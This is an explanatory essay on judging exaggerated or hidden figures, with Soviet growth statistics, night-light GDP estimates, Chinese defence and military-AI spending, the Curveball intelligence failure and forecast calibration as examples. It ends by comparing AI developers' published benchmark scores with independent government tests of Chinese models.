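Fraud by managers was only part of the problem, because Soviet statisticians also measured output in prices that made growth look faster than it was. Nove (1990) recalls in *Has Soviet Growth Ceased?* that the government claimed national income in 1950 was 17 times its 1913 level. The CIA's own index of industrial production grew by 8.6% a year from 1956 to 1959 and by 6.7% a year from 1960 to 1963. Official growth rates were about two percentage points higher, which over those eight years would make the official level about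 16% too high.

A steady gap of two points violates Nove's law, because the inflation factor has to grow every year to produce it. A constant factor would not distort the growth rate. A steadily rising one does, but an analyst can still use the figures to estimate changes in the growth rate. If the gap was about the same in both periods, the official statistics showed nearly the same slowdown as the CIA's index.

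Analysts also have to notice when the motive for misreporting changes. After market reforms began, Russian firms had a reason to underreport output to avoid tax. The Jamestown Foundation noted that some managers still exaggerated, for example to get bank loans, so nobody could be sure whether the total was too high or too low.

### Checking growth from space

Economists who doubt a government's growth figures for gross domestic product (GDP, a measure of output very similar to GNP) can compare them with satellite records of light at night, which the government doesn't report. Richer places usually burn more light. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) used these records to compare countries with different political systems.

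He asked how much reported GDP rises when light increases by a given amount, and whether the answer depends on how free a country is. He didn't assume that light measures output exactly. He measured freedom with the yearly ratings of Freedom House, an American organisation. Suppose that 10% more light goes with 3% more reported GDP in democracies, but 4.05% more in autocracies. If light and true output are related in the same way in both groups, the autocracies are reporting 1.35 times their true growth.

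Martinez's results suggest that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so true growth of 4% would be reported as 5.4%. Because the error compounds, reported GDP would be about 31% too high after 20 years, even if the first year's figure was accurate.

Magee and Doces's *Reconsidering Regime Type and Growth* also compares official figures with night lights, and estimates that dictatorships overstate growth by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points a year. Martinez's figure falls within this range when true growth is 4%. The agreement is encouraging, but both studies use the same kind of satellite data, so they could share an error.

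Another possible explanation is that autocracies produce output that emits less light. A country that grows by pumping oil, for example, might light few new streets. Martinez reports in an early draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), that differences in economic structure, urbanisation, electrification and the quality of statistical offices could not explain the pattern. His tests cannot rule out differences that nobody has measured.

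The timing of the exaggeration is better evidence, because it matches governments' motives to exaggerate. In the same draft, the gap between reported growth and light is larger in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country becomes ineligible for foreign aid. A poor country's government that exaggerates GDP may lose aid by making the country appear too rich, and once the country no longer qualifies, the government has less reason to hold back. It's hard to see why the relationship between light and true output would change just when a country loses eligibility.

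All governments would like to report faster growth, but the Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* points out that democracies face more checks. Soviet authorities executed the officials in charge of the 1937 census because they disliked its findings. A statistician who remembers that may well exaggerate without being told to.

The 35% estimate is an average over many countries and years, measured against democracies that may exaggerate a little themselves. An analyst could use 1.35 as the typical factor in the discounting calculation described earlier, with a wide spread around it, but shouldn't simply divide a particular autocracy's reported growth rate by 1.35 and take the result as the true rate.

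### China's defence budget

Governments that exaggerate their growth may understate their military spending. The Heritage Foundation (2024) compares China's official defence spending for 2017 with estimates by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

| Source | Spending in 2017 | Official figure divided by this estimate |
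| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese government | $154.4 billion | |
| IISS | $197.2 billion | 0.78 |
| SIPRI | $227.8 billion | 0.68 |

If either institute is right, the inflation factor is below 1. More recent estimates also exceed the announced budget, and they vary more. China announced a budget of about $235 billion for 2024. SIPRI estimated that year's spending at $314 billion, and the US Defense Department estimated it at $330 billion to $450 billion. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research institute, estimated spending in 2022 at $711 billion.

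Analysts disagree partly because they include different items. SIPRI adds the People's Armed Police, the coast guard, payments to retired soldiers, and military research funded by other parts of the government. China may leave these out to look less threatening, or because its ministries divide spending that way. American budgets have similar gaps. For instance, the Department of Energy pays for nuclear warheads, so an analyst who adds every hidden item for China should do the same for the United States.

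The other reason is prices, the same problem as with dollars and rubles. At market exchange rates, the money that pays one American soldier would pay several Chinese ones. The American Enterprise Institute adjusted for lower Chinese wages and prices, which accounts for much of the gap between its $711 billion estimate and SIPRI's. Its estimate therefore doesn't mean that China has hidden almost $500 billion of payments. The adjustment makes sense for soldiers' pay, but much less for an imported engine, which costs China the world price.

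### Contracts for military AI

Unlike a budget total, purchasing records can sometimes show whether an army is buying a particular technology, because an army that wants bids from companies has to describe what it needs. China's 2019 defence white paper announced that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and Chinese officers often write about AI transforming combat. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) checked what the army was actually buying.

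In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy searched more than 66,000 purchasing records that the Chinese army and state-owned defence companies published over eight months of 2020. They found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment, about a third of them for autonomous vehicles, including drones. Other large groups were for intelligence analysis, and for maintenance and logistics, where software predicts which parts will fail. Many suppliers were young private companies.

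The researchers estimated that the Chinese army was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly 1% of the official defence budget. They judged this broadly comparable with American military spending on AI. So the army was backing the talk of intelligent warfare with substantial spending, but much of the money was going to fairly ordinary uses.

Public contracts miss a lot:

- The army doesn't publish its most secret purchases.
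- State-owned companies and military laboratories can develop software themselves without buying it.
- A missile may contain AI that doesn't appear in the contract's description.

These gaps bias the estimate downward, but suppliers may inflate it by calling ordinary software "intelligent" to win contracts. The total is therefore a less reliable minimum than a count of photographed missiles. A contract also shows only that somebody agreed to pay for equipment, which may arrive late or not work.

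A later CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies were still among the biggest winners, but about three-quarters of the suppliers that won at least two contracts came from outside the traditional defence industry. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) examined the army's requests for proposals, which are issued before anyone has agreed to supply what it wants. Many are for software to help commanders combine information and make decisions faster. These requests are good evidence of the army's ambitions and may also be evidence of its weaknesses, since an army has less reason to ask for something it already has.

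Chinese military writers are often less confident than the slogans suggest. Even the 2019 white paper admits that the army lags far behind the world's leading militaries. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed 59 Chinese journal articles and found military and industry experts worried about poor data, weak networks and systems that might fail in combat. These experts may have wanted larger research budgets, which would give them a reason to exaggerate the problems. Their complaints are still useful because they were writing for colleagues who could check their claims.

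The contracts can be used to measure growth only if both studies' searches missed the same share of them, which is Nove's assumption about Soviet managers applied to missing records. The 2021 study found about 43 contracts a month and the 2025 study about 119 notices a month, nearly three times as many. But the two studies collected and classified their records differently, and the army may have changed how much it publishes. An analyst could test the assumption by running the same search on the same websites for every year, and by checking whether contracts for ordinary goods, such as trucks, had become more or less common over the same period.

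## Combining the evidence, and how accurate the estimates are

Photographs, contracts and serial numbers are evidence of slightly different things, so an analyst has to combine them to estimate how many missiles a country has. He can start with the evidence that sets firm limits. In the invented missile case, the photographs set a minimum of 180 missiles and the engine count sets a maximum of 450.

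He can then divide the remaining range into hypotheses and ask what evidence he would expect to see under each. Suppose he thinks a small force (180 to 270 missiles) is 50% likely, a medium one (271 to 360) 30% likely and a large one (361 to 450) 20% likely. He then learns that trains have been carrying a lot of rocket fuel to the missile bases, and that the army has paraded 60 missiles through the capital.

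| | Small force | Medium force | Large force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability before the new evidence | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Chance of seeing the fuel trains | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Chance of seeing the parade | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Probability after both | 15% | 33% | 52% |

He gets the last row by multiplying the three numbers in each column and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. The trains account for most of the change, and would alone raise the probability of a large force from 20% to 46%. He learns little from the parade, because even a small force could supply 60 missiles, or wooden copies of them. If the ministry would have claimed 1,000 missiles however many it had, he learns nothing from its boast.

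The weight of each item depends on how easily the ministry could have faked it. The analyst gave only a 10% chance of seeing the fuel trains if the force was small, because running them for months is expensive. If he learns that the tank wagons may have been empty, he might raise that chance to 50%, and the chance for a medium force to 55%. The trains would then raise the probability of a large force only from 20% to 22%.

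With the original numbers, he can publish an 85% probability that the country has between 271 and 450 missiles, which is more useful than writing that it "probably" has a substantial force. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded the percentages in 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to match common verbal categories, including those recommended to intelligence analysts. The rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate.

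### Three reports from one source

We can multiply the numbers in the table only if the items are independent, meaning that once we know the size of the force, seeing the trains doesn't make the parade any more or less likely. Reports from people often aren't independent in this sense.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a country has a secret weapon, or odds of 1 to 9. He then gets three reports that it does, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the reports are independent, he multiplies the odds by 3 three times and gets 27 to 9, or 75%. If all three repeat what one man said, he should multiply only once, which gives 3 to 9, or 25%.

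Often an analyst won't know whether three reports come from independent sources or from one man. Suppose he thinks there is a 50% chance that one man is behind all three, and that each original source would report the weapon 90% of the time if it exists and 30% of the time if it doesn't. The probability that the weapon exists is then about 36%, lower than the 50% he would get by averaging the answers for the two cases. The average is too high because false reports that agree are much more likely to have one origin. If the weapon doesn't exist, a single source would be wrong 30% of the time, but three independent sources would all be wrong together only 2.7% of the time.

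To find out, the analyst has to trace each report back to whoever first saw or heard what it describes. This is hard because intelligence services hide their sources' names, even from each other.

### Iraq before 2003

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had biological weapons, and that its programme was larger and more advanced than before the 1991 Gulf War. In the late 1990s they had said only that Iraq could have such weapons. The new judgement relied mainly on an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who claimed that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. German intelligence questioned him and passed his statements to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which turned them into almost 100 reports.

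US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations Security Council in February 2003 that Iraq had stockpiles of biological weapons. According to the National Security Archive, the CIA data behind this claim came mainly, and indirectly, from a source known as Curveball.

After the invasion, an American-led team called the Iraq Survey Group looked for the weapons. A presidential commission, usually known as the WMD Commission, summarised the team's findings in 2005. The team found no stockpiles of biological weapons, no mobile factories, no substantial chemical stockpiles and no attempt to rebuild the nuclear programme after 1991. Almost the only correct pre-war judgement was that Iraq had missiles with a longer range than the United Nations allowed. The Arms Control Association quotes the commission's verdict that the agencies were "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgements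 about Iraq's suspected weapons.

Curveball made up his story about mobile biological facilities. A second source appeared to support it by reporting such facilities, but he was also a fabricator. He was linked to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted the United States to remove Saddam Hussein. Two people who have never met can tell similar lies if both know what their listeners fear, so separate sources are not always independent.

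According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, the commission called the reliance on Curveball and the failure to scrutinise his claims the "primary reason" for the error about biological weapons. The commission also found that he had influenced assessments on subjects where he claimed no inside knowledge. A reader might have thought that separate conclusions about different weapons supported each other, when one man's story had helped to produce several of them.

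Signs of trouble with Curveball appeared well before the October 2002 estimate. The commission said analysts resisted any information that could undermine him and were "unduly wedded" to a source who supported their assumptions (findings reprinted by OnTheIssues). The resistance continued after the invasion. A CIA analyst in Iraq in the summer and autumn of 2003 reported serious doubts about his claims. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) highlights the commission's account of how the CIA removed two analysts from their positions for "causing waves" about him, although the commission found no evidence of political pressure on the intelligence.

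In this case the exaggeration came from the analysts. Iraq's government truthfully said in public that it had no such weapons. The analysts had reasons to disbelieve it, since it had hidden weapons work in the 1990s and had never fully accounted for its old stockpiles. Saddam also preferred to leave some doubt because he thought certainty would encourage his enemies to attack.

The analysts went wrong when they took a lack of evidence to mean that Iraq was hiding its weapons well. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that weapons exist, and thinks inspectors would have a 60% chance of finding them if they did. If the inspectors find nothing, his odds should fall from 9:1 to 3.6:1, a probability of about 78%. If he thinks Iraq hides weapons so well that inspectors would find nothing either way, he should stay at 90%, but then no inspection of this kind could reassure him. He can't reasonably become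 *more* confident because the inspectors found nothing, since that would imply that finding weapons should make him less confident.

Signs of active hiding are different. Trucks leaving a site the night before an inspection are some evidence that there was something to move.

### How officers read the source grades

NATO's letter and number grades, described at the start, should help with a source like Curveball because they rate his record separately from the content of his reports. Whether they help depends partly on readers understanding a grade the same way as the person who gave it. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, tested this on 37 US Army captains finishing an intelligence course.

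The captains estimated the probability that reports with various grades were true, and did so again two weeks later. Each captain's two sets of estimates were fairly consistent, but the captains differed widely from one another. For a report from a "fairly reliable" source, grade C, their estimates ranged from 40% to 80%. Those are odds of 2 to 3 and 4 to 1, so the most trusting captain's odds were six times those of the most sceptical.

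They also gave the number much more weight than the letter. On average they thought an E1 report (unreliable source, confirmed by others) was about 75% likely to be true, and an A5 report (completely reliable source, improbable content) about 38%. Only ten of the 37 treated the two scales as independent, although the army manual told them to. The rest expected a source with a good letter to have a good number as well. Samet also describes an earlier field exercise in which B2 made up 74% of the grades officers gave, so the grades were of little use for telling reports apart.

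Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 non-analysts. Both groups generally gave the letter and the number about equal weight when judging how accurate or useful a report was, but gave the letter more weight when judging how trustworthy it was. Samet's result may differ because his captains were deciding whether a camp would be attacked, while the later participants saw only the grades.

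An earlier study suggested that people judge a report less consistently when its letter and number conflict, as in A5. Kelly and her colleagues used a different measure of consistency and found instead that judgements were most consistent when the two grades disagreed moderately. A reanalysis of the earlier data showed the same pattern, so the original finding may have come from how the researchers scored the answers.

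Samet suggested replacing both scales with one number for the probability that a report is true, which would remove the ambiguity about what C means. An analyst would still need to know the reports' origins, because the number wouldn't show that ten reports came from one man.

### Testing the analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies also teach methods for weighing a whole body of evidence. The best known is the *analysis of competing hypotheses*, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer devised to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what we already believe. The analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis, and prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

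This method can give the wrong answer when one hypothesis was much more likely to begin with. Suppose 5% of the large chemical plants in a country are secret weapons factories and the rest make fertiliser. Armed guards protect 90% of the weapons factories and 30% of the fertiliser plants. An analyst who sees guards at a plant might mark them as consistent with weapons and inconsistent with fertiliser, and so favour the weapons hypothesis. But the probability that the plant is a weapons factory is only about 14%, because there are so many more fertiliser plants.

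In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to work on a problem with a known correct answer, either with or without the technique. The trained analysts didn't follow all of the steps. The evidence that the technique reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have increased inconsistency and error. Analysts who used it were also less likely to take account of how common each possibility was initially. Dhami et al. point out that the technique departs from Bayes' theorem, the rule behind the calculations above, when some hypotheses start out much more likely than others, as they did in this experiment.

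*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) had already reported that the analysts without the technique were somewhat more accurate. But both papers describe the same experiment, so their results aren't independent. The 2018 paper also reported that adjusting each analyst's probabilities afterwards so that they added up to 100%, and then averaging across analysts, cut the error by 61%.

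In a separate experiment, Karvetski and Mandel (2023), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tested the technique on evidence of uncertain quality, which is closer to real intelligence work. They gave 227 participants reports that varied in source reliability and credibility. Participants who used the technique gave probabilities that were no more coherent than those from participants who didn't use it.

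Supporters could reply that these tests miss the main benefit, which is making analysts write down explanations they would otherwise ignore. The experimenters supplied the hypotheses, whereas the analysts working on Iraq needed someone to suggest that Saddam was being evasive about weapons he didn't have. That is a reasonable argument for listing hypotheses, but not much of one for choosing between them by counting inconsistencies.

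### How often intelligence forecasts come true

Mandel and Irwin (2021) say in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations don't know how accurate they are because they don't keep track. One Canadian unit did record its probabilities, so they could be checked.

In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) studied 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts of the Middle East and Africa made between 2005 and 2011. A typical forecast gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war within six months. For 94% of the forecasts, the stated probability was above 50% and the event happened, or below 50% and it didn't. The analysts' Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), was 0.074. A perfect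 forecaster would score 0, and one who always gave the overall frequency of the events as the probability would have scored 0.240.

The analysts were, if anything, too cautious. Treating their 75% forecasts as 90% and their 90% forecasts as certain, with similar changes at the low end, cut the average gap between forecast probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6.

The main results leave out forecasts whose outcomes were ambiguous or whose wording was too vague to convert into a number. When Mandel and Barnes scored the vague forecasts as 50%, the average Brier score rose only to 0.097, so the exclusions don't explain the good result.

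Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, suspected that many of the questions were easy. The analysts had answered over half of them almost perfectly, and 96% of the forecasts covered less than a year. Experts had also rated the questions' difficulty after the events, when a surprising outcome can look obvious. A follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, scored another 2,013 forecasts and again found that the analysts were accurate but too cautious. They did as well on the key judgements of their reports as on the rest, which is some evidence that easy topics don't explain the result.

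Officials did much worse in a survey. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials, who estimated the chance that various statements were true. When they said 90%, the statements were true only 57% of the time. About two-thirds of the officials scored worse than they would have by answering 50% to everything. Applying the Canadian correction to these officials, by treating their 90% as certain, would make their estimates less accurate.

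The studies measured different things. Friedman's officials gave intuitive answers to a survey, whereas the Canadian analysts had to defend their forecasts, which managers reviewed. Officials who first spent about two minutes reading about other people's overconfidence did better, averaging a Brier score of 0.274 instead of 0.291, but still worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

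Results for American intelligence reports are mixed. Friedman cites a study by Miller of 199 judgements in National Intelligence Estimates about the spread of nuclear weapons. The judgements were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. Stastny and Lehner found that 99 forecasts by American analysts were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others.

### Why counting missiles is harder

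Analysts who forecast events well may not estimate hidden quantities well. For many questions about the next six months, a forecaster can safely answer that nothing much will change, but an analyst estimating how many missiles are in a tunnel has no similar default. Forecasters also usually learn soon whether they were right, because most events become public. Analysts may wait decades to learn how many missiles a country had, while its government tries to mislead them.

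The size of the error also matters more. An analyst who says a country probably has more than 100 missiles is right whether it has 110 or 1,000, but an army deciding how many interceptors to buy needs to know which.

Friedman's survey is probably closer to the problem of hidden quantities than the Canadian study, because most of its questions were about current facts. One was whether NATO had more than 15,000 troops in Afghanistan. The officials were especially prone to believe false statements, which is worrying for anyone who has to judge boasts. Statements they rated 90% likely to be true were true 33 percentage points less often than they thought, whereas those they rated 10% likely were true 22 points more often.

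A fair test of quantity estimates would collect many ranges that analysts gave a 90% chance of containing the true number, and count how many did. If only half did, the ranges were too narrow. The early American ranges for Soviet missiles in mid-1961 would have counted as misses, since even their low ends were far above the true number of four. The test could include only cases where the true number later became known, and these may not be typical.

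### When underestimates bring more blame

Tetlock and Mellers point out that a Brier score treats overprediction and underprediction as equally bad, but the public usually doesn't. An analyst who fails to predict the start of a world war is unlikely to be praised for being right about everything else. An agency that knows this has a reason to publish high estimates even if its analysts are honest.

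Suppose an agency director expects each missile missing from his estimate to bring him three times as much blame as each extra one. He can minimise the blame he expects by publishing a figure that has a 75% chance of being too high. With the earlier estimate, whose median was 316 missiles, he would publish about 416. If each missing missile brought nine times as much blame, he would publish about 530.

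The problem gets worse when several people do this in turn. If the people who collect the intelligence raise the estimate from 316 to 416, and the analysts and then the military planners each add the same proportion, the final figure is about 720. Under the original estimate, there was only about a 2% chance that the country had that many. Nobody has lied, and each person may think he has added a sensible margin.

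Agencies also react to their last mistake. American intelligence underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 war and overestimated it in 2002. Tetlock and Mellers describe this as the crudest form of learning, in which an agency changes only how readily it raises the alarm. It then misses fewer threats and raises more false alarms, or the reverse, but it gets no better at telling which threats are real.

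Planners have good reason to use a high number. An air-defence commander who prepares for 316 missiles and faces 500 may lose a city, which is worse than wasting some money by preparing for too many. Interceptors take years to build, so he can't wait until he knows how many missiles he will face. The enemy may also build more in the meantime.

But this argument is about how many interceptors to buy, and it doesn't make 500 a better estimate of how many missiles exist. Other people will use the same figure for other decisions. A negotiator who thinks the other side has 500 missiles may reject a fair treaty, and a government that overestimates a threat may start a war to remove it. Planners who don't know that the figure already includes a margin will probably add their own.

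The analyst should therefore publish his median and range, and let each user choose a margin openly. The air-defence commander might plan for 530 missiles, which has a 90% chance of being enough, while the negotiator starts from the median of 316. An agency that publishes 316, with a 95% range of 143 to 703, will probably still take some blame if the country turns out to have 600. But investigators could check whether the true number falls outside the agency's ranges more often than the expected 5% of the time, which they can't do if it publishes a single figure with a hidden margin.

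## AI laboratories' reported results and independent tests

A company that announces a new AI model usually publishes the model's scores on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. Outsiders can check many of these scores once the model is public, but a company can exaggerate even when its scores are accurate. It can report only the tests its model does well on, run the model under unusually favourable conditions, or overstate what a score means.

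### Are the scores accurate?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested one model from each of eight developers on GPQA Diamond and compared the results with the published scores. GPQA Diamond is a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference | Epoch's standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
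| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. Mistral published no GPQA score of its own, so Epoch used a third party's result that the company had endorsed.

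Six of the other seven developers reported a higher score than Epoch measured. Chance alone would produce six or more higher scores out of seven about 6% of the time. The average difference is 1.1 points, with a 95% range of roughly −0.9 to 3.1, so the data fit both honest reporting and a small inflation across developers. A 3-point difference would be an inflation factor of only about 1.04.

Epoch's test is less informative about any single model. Its standard errors are 2 to 3 points, so a developer could add four points to its model's score, and in some cases six, before the difference became statistically significant. It could do this without lying, for example by asking the model each question many times and submitting the most common answer. Epoch found no evidence that anyone had done this.

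Developers also have good reason to report their GPQA Diamond scores honestly, because they know that outsiders will run the benchmark too. Accurate GPQA scores, like the accurate Soviet announcements of missile tests, are therefore only weak evidence for the accuracy of claims that outsiders can't check.

### Choosing which tests to report

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they released 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 different benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. A few, including GPQA Diamond, were widely used. The researchers think it unlikely that companies show the public everything they test internally.

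Developers have a lot of freedom to choose which results they publish. Suppose a company compares its model with a rival's on 20 benchmarks. Its model trails by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 8 points across benchmarks. If the company publishes only its eight best results, its model will typically appear about 2 points ahead. Anyone who reruns those eight tests will get the same scores and may conclude that the company was honest.

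Developers also have innocent reasons to choose different tests. A company that sells a programming assistant, for example, will naturally report programming results. To find out how much the choice matters, an outsider has to run tests the developer didn't choose.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro on the government's tests

In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese *open-weight* model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. According to CAISI (2026), DeepSeek's own results made V4 Pro look about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's tests, it performed more like OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old. A model's *capability lag* is the time between the release of a leading model and its own release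 at a matching level, so V4 Pro's lag was about two months by DeepSeek's results and about eight months by CAISI's.

CAISI ran V4 Pro on hardware it rented, with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond. A false score or a badly configured model therefore probably doesn't explain the difference. CAISI had also committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which V4 Pro did worst.

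| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | Software | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
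| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of these nine benchmarks. Someone who published only those four could use the government's own data to report accurately that V4 Pro was the better model.

The two software tests are SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes real faults in well-known public programs, and PortBench, in which it rewrites a program in another programming language. V4 Pro was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified and 34 points behind on PortBench. PortBench is a *held-out test*, which means its tasks are not public and a developer cannot train a model on them.

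OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper model, had almost the same pair of scores as DeepSeek's model, with 73% on SWE-bench Verified and 41% on PortBench, so the gap between the two scores does not by itself show that DeepSeek trained its model on the public test. Either both companies' models benefited from exposure to that test, or PortBench is better at separating strong models from weaker ones, and we can't determine which from the scores alone. An earlier CAISI test makes the second explanation more plausible. In late 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 3 points behind GPT-5 on GPQA but 33 points behind on Cybench, a public set of cybersecurity tasks. So a model can do well on exam questions and badly on long practical tasks even when all the tests are public.

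### Turning the results into one number

To compare models overall, CAISI uses a method that psychologists developed for exams, called *item response theory*. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and assumes that the probability of success is:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of many models on many tasks.

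Under this formula, the odds of success are e^(θ − δ). When we compare two models on the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the stronger model's odds are higher by the same factor on every task. CAISI rescales the abilities so that 400 points correspond to a factor of ten in the odds.

GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. This 460-point gap means that V4 Pro's odds of solving a task are lower by a factor of 10^(460 ÷ 400), or about 14. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 80% of the time, or at odds of 4 to 1, V4 Pro's odds are about 0.28 to 1, so it would solve the task about 22% of the time. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 88% of the time, so easy tests can make the two models look similar.

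Each score has a margin of error of about 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the factor is probably between 11 and 18.

V4 Pro's odds of success are lower than GPT-5.5's by a factor well below 14 on every one of the nine benchmarks except one on which GPT-5.5 made no mistakes. On PortBench, the total scores give a factor of only about 4.5. Part of the reason is that a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. If GPT-5.5 solved half the tasks on a test 99% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, it would average about 75%. With odds 14 times lower on every task, V4 Pro would solve 88% of the easy half and 7% of the hard half, for an average of 47%. Comparing the two averages would give a factor of only about 3.

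The model's main assumption, that a single score can capture ability, is doubtful. CAISI rated V4 Pro 199 points below Opus 4.6, so V4 Pro should have done worse on every benchmark. Instead, it did better in mathematics and much worse in cybersecurity and abstract reasoning. Lambert (2026) objects on these grounds in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* to treating the gap between open and closed models as a single distance, since this hides which capabilities the models have.

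### Objections to the government's result

CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that it probably has a political agenda. CAISI's 2025 announcement about DeepSeek warned that the company's models might threaten national security. Such an agenda could bias its results in either direction. An agency might understate Chinese capabilities to show that American policy is working, or overstate them to justify new restrictions, much as the US Air Force overestimated Soviet missiles.

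CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese companies. It found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, by as much as 53%. These results are hard to explain if CAISI's aim was simply to discredit DeepSeek, though they don't prove that it is impartial.

Outsiders can't rerun PortBench, so they have to trust CAISI's results, just as they have to trust a company's results on its internal tests. But one of V4 Pro's largest deficits was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, whose tasks are public, so the evidence for the lag doesn't come entirely from secret tests. V4 Pro's score on that benchmark is less certain, though, because CAISI estimated it from only some of the tasks.

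CAISI's result, like DeepSeek's, depends on the choice of tests. CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects. For one of them, abstract reasoning, it tested V4 Pro only on ARC-AGI-2, a partly private set of puzzles. Committing to tests in advance prevents an agency from choosing the ones that give the answer it wants, but another agency could commit to a different, equally sensible list and get a different lag. The Decoder notes that CAISI showed the American lead growing, while an index by the company Artificial Analysis showed it holding fairly steady.

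### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Two months later, CAISI tested another Chinese open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Z.ai released it on 16 June 2026 and claimed that its coding ability was roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) agrees with the company that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding. On PortBench, however, GLM-5.2 scored about 42%, well below the older Opus 4.6 and no better than V4 Pro.

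Overall, CAISI placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. That is a lag of about six months, compared with eight for V4 Pro. Some of the two-month improvement may come from the change of tests rather than from Chinese progress, because CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 include no test of abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest subjects.

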